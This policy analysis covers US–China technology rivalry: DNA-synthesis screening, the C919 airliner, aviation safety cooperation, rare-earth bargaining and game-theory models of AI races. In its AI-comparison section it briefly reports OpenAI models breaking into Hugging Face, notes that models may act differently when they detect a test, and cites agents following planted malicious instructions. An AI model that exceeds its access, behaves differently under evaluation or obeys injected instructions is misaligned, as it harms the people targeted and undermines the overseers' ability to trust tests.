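*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general AI models, biological data, specialised biological models and DNA synthesis as separate points at which an attack could be stopped. Synthesis looks the most promising for agreement between the United States and China. Someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to make it, and screening DNA orders can stop them whichever country's model they used. Neither government would have to reveal its models' weights or trust the other's developers. Each would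 benefit from requiring screening at home even if the other did not, but far less than if both did, because DNA can be mailed across borders.

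## Why is China still behind in aircraft, and what does aviation show about safety between rivals?

China can design and assemble a modern airliner, but it still imports the engines and delivers very few planes. Its airlines have gone from one of the world's worst safety records to one of the best, with a good deal of American help. Aviation is an encouraging example of rivals cooperating on safety, but AI lacks several of the conditions that made this cooperation work.

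### Why jet engines and airliners are hard to copy

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a turbine. Hotter gas makes the engine more efficient, and in modern engines the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. The blades survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy, with tiny channels inside for cooling air, and coat it with ceramic. A competitor can learn a blade's shape and composition by cutting it up, but not how to cast thousands of blades with almost no defects.

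Some faults also appear only after years of take-offs and landings. The C919's engine, the LEAP-1C, comes from CFM International, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. CFM's previous engine family had flown more than a billion hours by 2018, which gave its engineers a long record of what wears out and when. Even experienced companies make expensive mistakes. Pratt & Whitney, which has built aircraft engines since 1925, disclosed in 2023 that contaminated metal had got into parts of its newest airliner engine, and airlines had to ground hundreds of planes for inspection.

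China makes engines for its fighters, but air forces tolerate higher fuel use and more frequent overhauls than airlines do. CSIS classes jet engines and the lithography machines that print chips as "precision" technologies, which depend on decades-long partnerships and demanding certification. Subsidies help less with jet engines than they did with solar panels, because they can't substitute for twenty years of service records.

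An airliner maker also needs suppliers for thousands of other parts, and mechanics and spares wherever its planes fly. Wu (2026) notes in *Beyond Western Validation* that slow delivery of spare parts hurt exports of Russia's Superjet and an earlier Chinese turboprop, the MA-60.

### Where the C919 stands

The state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) delivered 16 of its C919 jets in 2025, against an original target of 75. China's three big state airlines expected another 33 in 2026 but had received only 12 by early December, according to Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026). Airbus delivers about 600 jets from its competing A320 family a year.

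China is still behind in aircraft despite ample demand for the C919. On 7 December, the first day of the Zhuhai air show, Chinese airlines and leasing companies ordered 210 more C919s, which would take COMAC 13 years to build at its 2025 pace. The planes already in service are also fairly busy. Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026) reported that each C919 averaged 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 3.7 for the A320.

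Chinese state companies build most of the airframe, but Western companies supply the engines and many of the other systems. Honeywell, for example, provides flight controls, and Germany's Liebherr provides the landing gear. This gives Washington a chokepoint, and in 2025 it temporarily suspended licences for the engines. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* partly blames poor access to Western engines and avionics for a 35 per cent fall in COMAC's deliveries across all its models. It adds that Chinese replacements would protect COMAC from US restrictions, but foreign airlines may trust them less.

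The most important replacement is the CJ-1000A engine, which the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China is developing. Its designers want it to burn 7 per cent less fuel than the LEAP-1C, an ambitious target for a country's first large airliner engine. It has passed most of its safety tests and could get a Chinese certificate in 2027 or 2028, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026). COMAC must then fly the engine on the C919 and have the combination approved, because a new engine changes the loads on the wing and the aircraft's handling.

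The developers originally hoped to have the CJ-1000A engine in service by 2020. *Auf Luftfahrtschau in Zhuhai wird Neues zum C919-Triebwerk erwartet* reports that analysts now expect 2028 to 2030 at the earliest. The 2028 date looks optimistic if the engine might not be certified until that year.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is deciding whether to certify the C919. EASA pilots spent months in Shanghai putting the jet through deliberate stalls and spins and found "no major hardware risks", according to two sources cited in *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). Flight tests are part of the third of EASA's four certification steps, and nobody has given a date for approval. In 2025, EASA's head estimated that the process would take three to six more years.

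### How countries check each other's aircraft

No global authority certifies aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards and audits whether governments can enforce them. It can't ground a plane or fine anyone, and a member that departs from a standard usually only has to notify ICAO. The power lies with national regulators, which each decide which aircraft may fly in their territory.

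Before airlines can use a new aircraft or engine model, the regulator in the maker's country must approve the design by granting it a type certificate. The maker submits calculations and the results of ground and flight tests. Engine tests include sucking in birds, ice and water. Other countries then do their own review, called validation, which may be brief if they trust the first regulator and very long if they don't.

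After a crash, the country where it happened leads the investigation, but ICAO's rules entitle the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft to take part. The purpose is to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame. Many countries also collect reports of near misses. The American system, which NASA has run since 1976, removes the names of pilots and controllers who report mistakes and usually protects them from fines, so they have good reason to be honest.

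COMAC can sell some aircraft without American or European approval. Indonesia, Laos and Brunei have accepted its smaller jet, the C909, and on 9 November 2026 Thailand signed a memorandum on accepting products that China has certified. These regulators also made their own checks. Wu reports that Indonesia required an evacuation demonstration and 100 hours of trial flights. Still, no foreign airline has introduced the larger C919, and a Malaysian airline executive said that Western approval would improve the jet's chances (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*).

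Governments can also use certification as leverage. In 2026 China's regulator held up approvals for new Airbus planes for several months, reportedly to make EASA certify the C919 faster (Noude, 2026, *Le C919 contre l'A320*, drawing on Bloomberg). If the report is right, Beijing used its safety powers for a commercial purpose. It seems to have gained little, since EASA was still testing the plane that summer.

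### What American and Chinese regulators did together

Flying in China used to be dangerous. Between July 1992 and June 1994, three crashes at Nanjing, Guilin and Xi'an killed about 400 people. American companies wanted to sell planes there, and Chinese officials wanted to stop the accidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helped train Chinese inspectors, while Boeing trained thousands of pilots, mechanics and managers. In 2004 the two governments and a group of American companies set up a permanent cooperation programme.

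A bilateral aviation safety agreement followed in 2005. It lets the FAA and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) rely on parts of each other's certification work. Procedures the two regulators adopted in 2017 widened the range of products it covers. The agreement does not require either regulator to approve anything. FAA staff spent years watching the CAAC certify the C909, partly to judge how well the CAAC did its job, but the FAA has never certified that aircraft or the C919.

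Chinese airlines had no fatal crash between August 2010 and March 2022, while flying more than 100 million hours. American help was only part of the reason. China also replaced its Soviet aircraft, restricted new airlines and made carriers analyse data from their flight recorders, and flying became safer almost everywhere. But the FAA and Boeing supplied much of the training and many of the methods, and China probably could not have improved so quickly without them.

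The run ended in March 2022 with the crash of a China Eastern Boeing 737, which showed both the strength and the limits of the cooperation. American investigators helped to extract data from the flight recorders at their laboratory in Washington, even though relations were very poor. ICAO's rules call for a final report within a year if possible, but three years later China had still not published one. American officials had told reporters that the data suggested someone in the cockpit crashed the plane deliberately, which is harder for governments to share than a finding about a mechanical fault.

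### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, software called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The CAAC grounded China's 96 MAXs the next day, before any other national regulator had acted. It noted that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. On 12 March the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the plane. Most other major regulators grounded it anyway, and the FAA followed on 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite tracking.

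The two days mattered because hundreds of MAXs were in service, and every flight carried a risk that regulators didn't yet understand. The CAAC may have found it easier to act because the plane was American and the two countries were in a trade war. That is partly why a rival is useful as a second check. The FAA had certified the aircraft and worked closely with Boeing for decades, so grounding it meant admitting a mistake. The CAAC had less to lose, though Chinese airlines lost the use of 96 planes.

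But the second check had failed before the crashes. The CAAC and regulators elsewhere had accepted the MAX for service without catching the danger of MCAS. They had relied heavily on the FAA, which had delegated much of the work to Boeing.

The FAA then invited foreign regulators to examine what had gone wrong. Nine joined, including the CAAC, even though the US and China were in a trade war. Their October 2019 report found that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS, partly because Boeing's information about it was fragmented.

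China was much slower than the United States to let the MAX fly again. The FAA cleared it in November 2020 and the CAAC in December 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights on it until January 2023. Caution explained some of the delay, and the pandemic had reduced the need for planes. But many observers suspected that trade politics also contributed, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much. A rival's warning is therefore more convincing when it comes with evidence that others can check.

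### Does the comparison work for AI?

Nobody can hide the crash of an airliner, and its recorders usually survive, which helps investigators find the cause. Some AI failures are also obvious, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but others may never become known. A criminal who uses a model to write malware won't report it, and a developer may keep quiet about a model that misbehaves inside the company. Developers can keep logs of what their own systems do, much as aircraft carry recorders, but no one has such logs for an open-weight model that runs on a stranger's computer.

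A more serious problem with relying on visible accidents is how large an AI disaster could be. Aviation became safe by investigating crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, an investigation would come far too late. For the worst risks from AI, developers and governments would have to learn from near misses and tests.

Buyers reward safety less reliably in AI than in aviation. An airline that chooses a dangerous plane can lose its passengers, aircraft and reputation in one crash. Companies that buy AI want it to be accurate and to keep their data private, which gives developers a reason to invest in those kinds of safety. But the victims of an AI-assisted attack would mostly be strangers to the developer and its customers. Customers may even prefer a model with fewer safeguards, as Hugging Face did during the break-in.

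Compliance with a safety standard is also much harder to measure for AI than for aircraft. American and European rules require that any failure that could destroy an airliner be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers estimate this by testing parts and combining their failure rates. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model, because its behaviour depends on what people ask it and may change when it detects a test. Narrower properties are easier to measure, such as how often known tricks get round a model's safeguards. The MAX is a warning here too, because regulators certified it on wrong assumptions about how pilots would react to its software.

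A type certificate also applies to a fixed design. The C919 first flew in 2017 and received its Chinese certificate in 2022. AI developers release several generations of frontier models in five years, so a similar process for AI would have to be far quicker or approve the developer's methods instead of each model.

The biggest difference may be that the two countries share aircraft far more than they share AI. The CAAC could ground the MAX because Chinese airlines flew it, and EASA's pilots could test the C919 because COMAC wants to sell it in Europe. American labs don't offer their best models in China, so Chinese regulators have no approval to withhold, and the labs would lose no Chinese sales by refusing an inspection.

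American testers, by contrast, can examine China's open-weight models without permission. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The Commerce Secretary, who had an obvious interest in the result, promptly used the report to promote American AI. But because the weights are public, Chinese researchers can run the same kinds of test and dispute the findings.

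## How does a lead in one field become leverage in another?

A lead gives a country leverage when its rival needs the product and cannot quickly get it elsewhere. In 2025 China used its control of rare earths to win lower tariffs and looser American export controls. The resulting truce still holds, but it runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Why neither country leads everywhere

In January 2026, CSIS sorted technologies into four types by how widely they apply and how complex they are to produce, then compared countries on one example of each type.

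| Type | Examples | What success takes | Leader in the example studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | AI, advanced chips | Deep capital markets, research networks | United States (AI) |
| Precision | Jet engines, lithography | Decades-long partnerships, strict certification | United States (jet engines) |
| Production | High-end machine tools, which shape parts for other machines | Patient investors, constant vocational training | EU and Japan (machine tools) |
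| Base | Rare earths, batteries, steel | Coordinated supply chains, processing plants | China (rare earths) |

Each type suits a different kind of economy. American investors will invest heavily in an AI company that might earn an enormous return, but refining rare earths is polluting and earns little profit. Chinese refiners had state backing, so they could accept years of losses while foreign competitors closed. Similar long-term state support has not yet produced a certified Chinese jet engine.

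CSIS gives only one example per type, which is weak evidence, and its types hide some differences. For example, ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, so America's strength in precision technology depends partly on its allies. But CSIS is right that the types depend on one another, and this dependence lets a country use a lead in one field as leverage in another.

A product can give a country leverage even if the market for it is tiny. The US Geological Survey estimated that the United States imported $170 million worth of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, which is about what Nvidia earned every 12 hours that year. Ending those sales would do little harm to China's economy but would soon disrupt American factories that need the metals.

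### From rare earths to AI and robots

Rare earths are 17 metals so alike chemically that refiners need hundreds of steps to separate them. One of them, neodymium, makes the strongest permanent magnets when combined with iron and boron. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets working when they get hot. China makes about 90 per cent of these magnets.

Chip factories use small amounts of rare earths at several stages. Cerium oxide polishes surfaces, yttrium coatings protect the chambers where plasma etches circuits, and motors with rare-earth magnets position each wafer inside a lithography machine. Without that equipment, TSMC could not make Nvidia's AI chips. Yttrium also goes into the ceramic coating on jet engine blades, so a shortage would hurt another industry that America leads.

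Robots need far more magnets than chips do, because nearly every joint of a humanoid has an electric motor. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that China's new controls on magnets had affected production of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. He said Beijing wanted an assurance that the magnets would not go into weapons.

China also depends on American technology. Many of its humanoid robots use Nvidia computers, the C919 airliner has partly American engines, and Chinese chip designers use American software.

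Some of these shortages would take effect sooner than others. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it ran out of magnets. A chip factory uses much less material and can more easily keep a reserve, and chips already in data centres would keep working. A short embargo would therefore probably hurt car and robot makers well before it slowed AI.

### The bargaining of 2025 and 2026

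By March 2025 Trump had put an extra 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over the trade in fentanyl, an opioid. On 2 April he announced another 34 per cent. Two days later Beijing matched that increase and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Within about a week, the new tariffs had reached 145 per cent on Chinese goods and 125 per cent on American ones. In Geneva on 12 May, the two sides agreed to lower both rates by 115 percentage points (White House, 2025).

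Washington expected China's rare earth exports to resume and soon accused Beijing of holding up export licences. In late May the Commerce Department suspended licences to ship engines to COMAC. It also told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of the software engineers need to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip, to stop selling it to China without a licence. At talks in London in June, China promised faster licences for rare earths, and by early July Washington had lifted both restrictions.

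The second confrontation was more directly about AI. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. This "affiliates rule" made it harder for a blacklisted company to buy chips through a subsidiary. On 9 October Beijing announced that it would require permission for some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. It planned to review cases individually when the end use was advanced chips or AI with military potential. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

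Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. The White House set out the truce's terms in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and those of the Beijing summit in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

| Agreement | What China gave | What the United States gave |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Cut its new tariffs to 10%; promised to lift other retaliation | Cut its new tariffs to 30% |
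| London, June 2025 | Faster rare earth licences | Lifted the suspensions on engines and design software |
| Busan, October 2025 | Suspended the October controls; general licences for rare earths and four other minerals; 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year; an end to investigations of American chip companies | Halved the fentanyl tariff to 10%; suspended the affiliates rule and shipping measures for a year |
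| Beijing, May 2026 | 200 Boeing aircraft; at least $17 billion a year of other farm goods; a promise to address mineral shortages | No concessions listed by the White House |
| Washington, September 2026 | Proposed tariff cuts on $30 billion of American goods; coal purchases | Proposed tariff cuts on $30 billion of Chinese goods |

The White House has exaggerated the concessions it won from China on minerals. In November 2025 it described China's new licences as "the de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. Six months later it was again asking China to address shortages, naming yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. China's commerce ministry did not mention rare earths in its statement on the Beijing summit, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. In a June survey described in *US business group says some critical minerals are ‘nearly unobtainable’ from China* (2026),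 47 per cent of companies said they were looking for alternatives to China but had found none that would work. China has suspended some of its controls but can still restrict supply.

The September tariff cuts would be easier to carry out because they avoid the difficult industries. They cover goods such as American farm products, wood and cosmetics, and Chinese toys and small appliances, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026).

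### Why aircraft orders are useful to both sides

The order for 200 planes was Boeing's first major sale to China in nearly a decade. *Trump and Boeing say China agreed to buy 200 aircraft* (Yamat, 2026) reports that Trump said China could buy as many as 750, but Boeing confirmed only the 200 and did not specify the models.

Aircraft are a convenient concession for Beijing. Chinese airlines need far more planes than COMAC can deliver, so Beijing can present purchases the airlines want anyway as a favour to Washington. The government also approves large orders and can delay them if relations worsen. In April 2025 it told airlines to stop accepting Boeing jets, then let deliveries resume after the Geneva deal.

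A Boeing jet needs American parts for decades, so each one China buys gives Washington a little more leverage of the kind it used against COMAC.

### Does the truce still hold?

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the truce by two months, and it was in force in early December. On 9 November Beijing implemented its part of the extension by continuing its waivers for critical minerals and keeping a 24 per cent tariff on American goods suspended, according to gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026). Washington also extended its suspension of the affiliates rule, as Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

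Some of the promises remain unfulfilled. The September tariff cuts still had to be finalised in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China was on track with its soybean purchases but behind on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

The truce also leaves room for retaliation. On 5 August China barred its companies from dealing with seven American firms and organisations, and tightened controls on drone exports to the United States. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) describes this as a response to a series of American restrictions. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the measures "generally restrained". That is fair in one respect, since China left rare earths out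 of them.

A harder test came on 16 November, when Washington announced its rule on renting chips abroad. Global Times (2026) reports in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. Even so, Xi and Trump met cordially in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that a new Board of Trade had held its first meeting six days earlier and that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

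A dispute over tariffs could end the truce as easily as one over chips. The US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs before the Beijing summit, and Washington wants to replace them under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. Beijing has warned that it may adjust its own tariffs in response.

### What the bargaining means for AI governance

Mutual dependence can restrain both governments. In the best-documented case, in October 2025, China threatened new rare earth controls and Washington threatened a 100 per cent tariff, either of which would have hurt the other country badly. Within a month China had paused the controls and Washington had dropped the tariff, as TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) reported. Both leaders may have had other reasons to want a deal, but neither country could easily have replaced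 what it would have lost.

Dependence also gives the two governments things to trade. Washington, for example, released engines and software in return for faster mineral licences. They could in principle make similar trades for commitments on AI safety, but no public document shows that they have.

The danger is that a government will trade away measures meant to make AI safer. Something close to this happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. When Washington reversed its ban on selling the chip to China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of the trade deal over magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, so magnets were probably not the only reason. The suspension of the affiliates rule is a second case, and the White House lists it among the terms of the truce.

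Chip controls are only indirectly safety measures. Washington adopted them mainly for military reasons, though some supporters also hope to gain time for safety work. There is no documented case of either government giving up a testing requirement or another direct safety rule in exchange for minerals or aircraft, or of Washington relaxing chip controls in exchange for a Boeing order. Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 chip less than six weeks after the Busan truce, but the White House did not list the approval among its terms.

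Washington announced its November rule three days before a summit, which shows that it does not treat every chip control as negotiable. However, the truce expires on 10 January, before the 17 February deadline for existing data centres to obtain licences, so the rule could easily become part of the next negotiation. If companies expect that, they have less reason to spend money on complying, and Beijing has more reason to see safety arguments for chip controls as a bargaining tactic.

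### Pax Silica and other supply chains without China

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supplies that AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain were among the first members, and India joined in February 2026. The members have complementary strengths. For example, Australia mines rare earths, and Japan makes magnets and chip-making equipment.

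Supplying the minerals brings burdens that the buyers don't share. *Critical minerals policy framework linked to Pax Silica?* (Rosete, 2026) reports that critics in the Philippines suspect a presidential order on critical minerals was meant to assure investors that the country could meet Pax Silica's needs.

Washington is also paying for rare earth plants at home. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs America's main rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. In June 2026 it lent another refiner $500 million as part of a roughly $1 billion effort to expand American refining, according to *Rare-earth refiner gets $500M loan from Pentagon to build ‘Freedom Facility’* (Stutt, 2026). The same month, the G7 countries promised to coordinate their response if anyone restricted their access to critical minerals, according to Law360's *G7 Leaders Pledge To Secure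 Critical Mineral Supply Chains*.

Price guarantees matter because Chinese refiners could otherwise cut prices until a new competitor failed. Gonzalez (2026), in *Critical minerals processing*, adds that plants outside China will need competitive costs, technology, patient investors and foreign partners. Technology is a particular problem because China restricts exports of the equipment and know-how for processing rare earths, so a new refinery can reduce dependence on Chinese metals but still need Chinese equipment.

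Japan's experience suggests that reducing dependence on Chinese rare earths will take a long time. China cut off rare earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan responded by financing an Australian producer, Lynas, and building up stockpiles. More than a decade later, Japan still bought about 60 per cent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 per cent. Chinese supplies of dysprosium and terbium have been especially hard to replace.

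New mines and refineries also don't reduce the Pax Silica bloc's dependence on Taiwan for chips. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but it makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, and a Chinese blockade of the island could cut off the supply to every member at once.

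## In theory, does a race make developers less careful?

In most mathematical models, a race makes developers less careful. They take more risks when they are close together and when each fears the other's success. But if rushing could ruin both sides, each may do best by holding back, as long as it expects the other to do the same.

### How a lead affects safety

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and three quantities matter most:

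- Capability is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety is a level that each team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI, if it wins, will work as intended instead of causing a disaster.
- Enmity is how bad it is for a team if another team succeeds. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

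Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. If the winner builds a successful AI, it gets 1 point and every other team gets 1 point minus the level of enmity. Every team gets zero points if there is a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and both know these figures. If the leader chose total safety, the follower could make up the 0.2 gap and win with any safety level below 0.8. At an enmity of 1, the follower would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its precautions until the follower no longer wants to overtake it.

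A little algebra shows where that happens. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect the leader's safety × (1 − enmity). To overtake, it must set its own safety just below the leader's safety minus the lead, and that is also roughly what it can then expect to gain. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is no higher than the lead divided by enmity. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses:

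leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, or 1 if that is smaller

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can maintain total safety.

These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. In the model, one unit of capability is the amount a team could gain by abandoning all precautions, and nobody knows how many months of American lead over China that represents.

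### Why it can be dangerous to know a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know different amounts about each other. For two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
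| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. Such a team might well win without cutting precautions, and cutting them would then only make its victory more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

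The information in the model concerns capability, so the result may be an argument against publishing test scores. It is a weaker argument against letting inspectors into laboratories, because inspectors could confirm that a rival is keeping its precautions, which could make it easier for a country to keep its own.

More recent work is also more favorable to openness. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that countries compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. On balance, countries take fewer risks when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except in races where a small advantage almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues assume the most extreme race of this kind, in which the highest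 score always wins.

Countries can also take needless risks because they overestimate a rival. American physicists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany had given up its large-scale effort in 1942.

### How rivalry in other industries could matter

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss trade or other industries, but one might infer that rivalry over rare earths, robots or medicines would raise enmity in their model. An American government that already depends on China for magnets and batteries may be more alarmed that China could also win in AI. If its enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and the lead stayed at 0.2, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.25.

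The same reasoning applies to chip controls, which could increase both the American lead and the enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.4 despite the larger lead. Trade could reduce enmity. If each country benefits from the other's success, as American patients do from a good Chinese cancer drug, losing the race should seem less terrible.

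### When the country behind is the bigger danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead never makes the race less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that whether this holds depends on how hostile the two countries are and how capable the lagging country is. In its model, a country can deploy a technology immediately or wait until it has learned how to reduce the risks.

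If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it may gamble on a technology it does not yet understand. In that case, the danger to both countries falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

The two models differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume the stronger team always wins, so the weaker team's recklessness matters only by pushing the stronger team to take risks. If the weaker team has a real chance of winning by cutting corners, its recklessness could also cause a disaster directly. Controls that keep a hostile China slightly behind might therefore be riskier than either a very large American lead or no lead at all. This makes half-successful controls a concern, but it hardly justifies helping China catch up, since easing the hostility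 would also lower the risk.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire when countries are still holding back their riskiest technology. For example, an army may refuse to use an AI system that often mistakes civilian aircraft for missiles. If engineers halve its error rate, the army may start using it, which puts civilian aircraft at risk from a system that was previously unused. If countries are already using the technology, making it safer helps.

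### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race to develop AGI fits this description. In their model, two countries each decide whether to develop AGI carefully or to rush. One of them will get there first, and rushing improves a country's chances of being first. But if either country rushes, both suffer a shared harm, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons and war.

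Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that rushes. If both choose the same pace, their chances are equal. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It rushes and its rival is careful | 70 | 50 |
| It is careful and its rival rushes | 30 | 10 |
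| Both rush | 50 | 30 |

With a shared loss of 10, each country does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up with 50 instead of 60. With a loss of 30, a country does better by being careful if its rival is careful too. If its rival rushes, it should still rush, because it will suffer the shared loss anyway. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a stag hunt, and the difficulty is that each country has to trust the other to be careful.

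The change happens when the shared harm equals what a country gains by rushing. That gain is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where x is a careful country's chance of beating one that rushes, and A and B are the values of coming first and second. Here the gain is 0.25 × 80, or 20.

The payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival before it should be careful itself. Its confidence that the rival will be careful must be greater than the gain from rushing divided by the shared loss. If the gain is 20 and the shared loss is 30, the country must be more than two-thirds sure. If the shared loss is 100, it only needs to be more than 20 per cent sure.

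*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that countries could have good reason to hold back even if verification were "far from perfect". In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. (The paper's table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and restraint alone, which would make restraint the better choice in every case.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. The conclusion may be true, but Katzke and Futerman chose the payoffs, and different ones could require a country to be much more confident that its rival will hold back.

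*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates how likely catastrophe must be before trust becomes the main problem in a race to superintelligence. If catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10 per cent. At that threshold, a country that builds alone has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 9. Its expected gain is zero, so it might as well hold back if its rival does. If catastrophe would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

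One reader objected that some people may value victory as highly as they fear catastrophe, for example because they hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. For them, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on what a few leaders want.

According to the same post, the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, since nobody loses if both sides hold back. But fear of losing still makes an agreement harder, because the worse it is to lose, the more a country would suffer if it held back and its rival cheated. At exactly 10 per cent in the example, a country would need to be certain that its rival would hold back.

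Without an agreement, the danger of superintelligence may not stop anyone from building it. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent would reverse that decision.

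In the RAND report's model, the outcome also changes when countries choose repeatedly. If one cheats this year, the other can rush next year, and fear of this may keep both careful. Cooperation is easiest when both sides think AGI is probably some way off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If either believes that AGI could arrive within months, it has much less reason to fear retaliation, because the other may have no chance to respond.

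### The argument that a lead buys time

Many people who worry about close races conclude that the United States should get further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a comfortable lead would let American developers use some of that time for safety work, while a lead of only a month or two would force them to rush. He regards a safety treaty as fanciful because each side would be too tempted to break it and seize a permanent advantage.

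Amodei made a related proposal the same year for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperated.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports part of this argument. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader has no reason to cut precautions.

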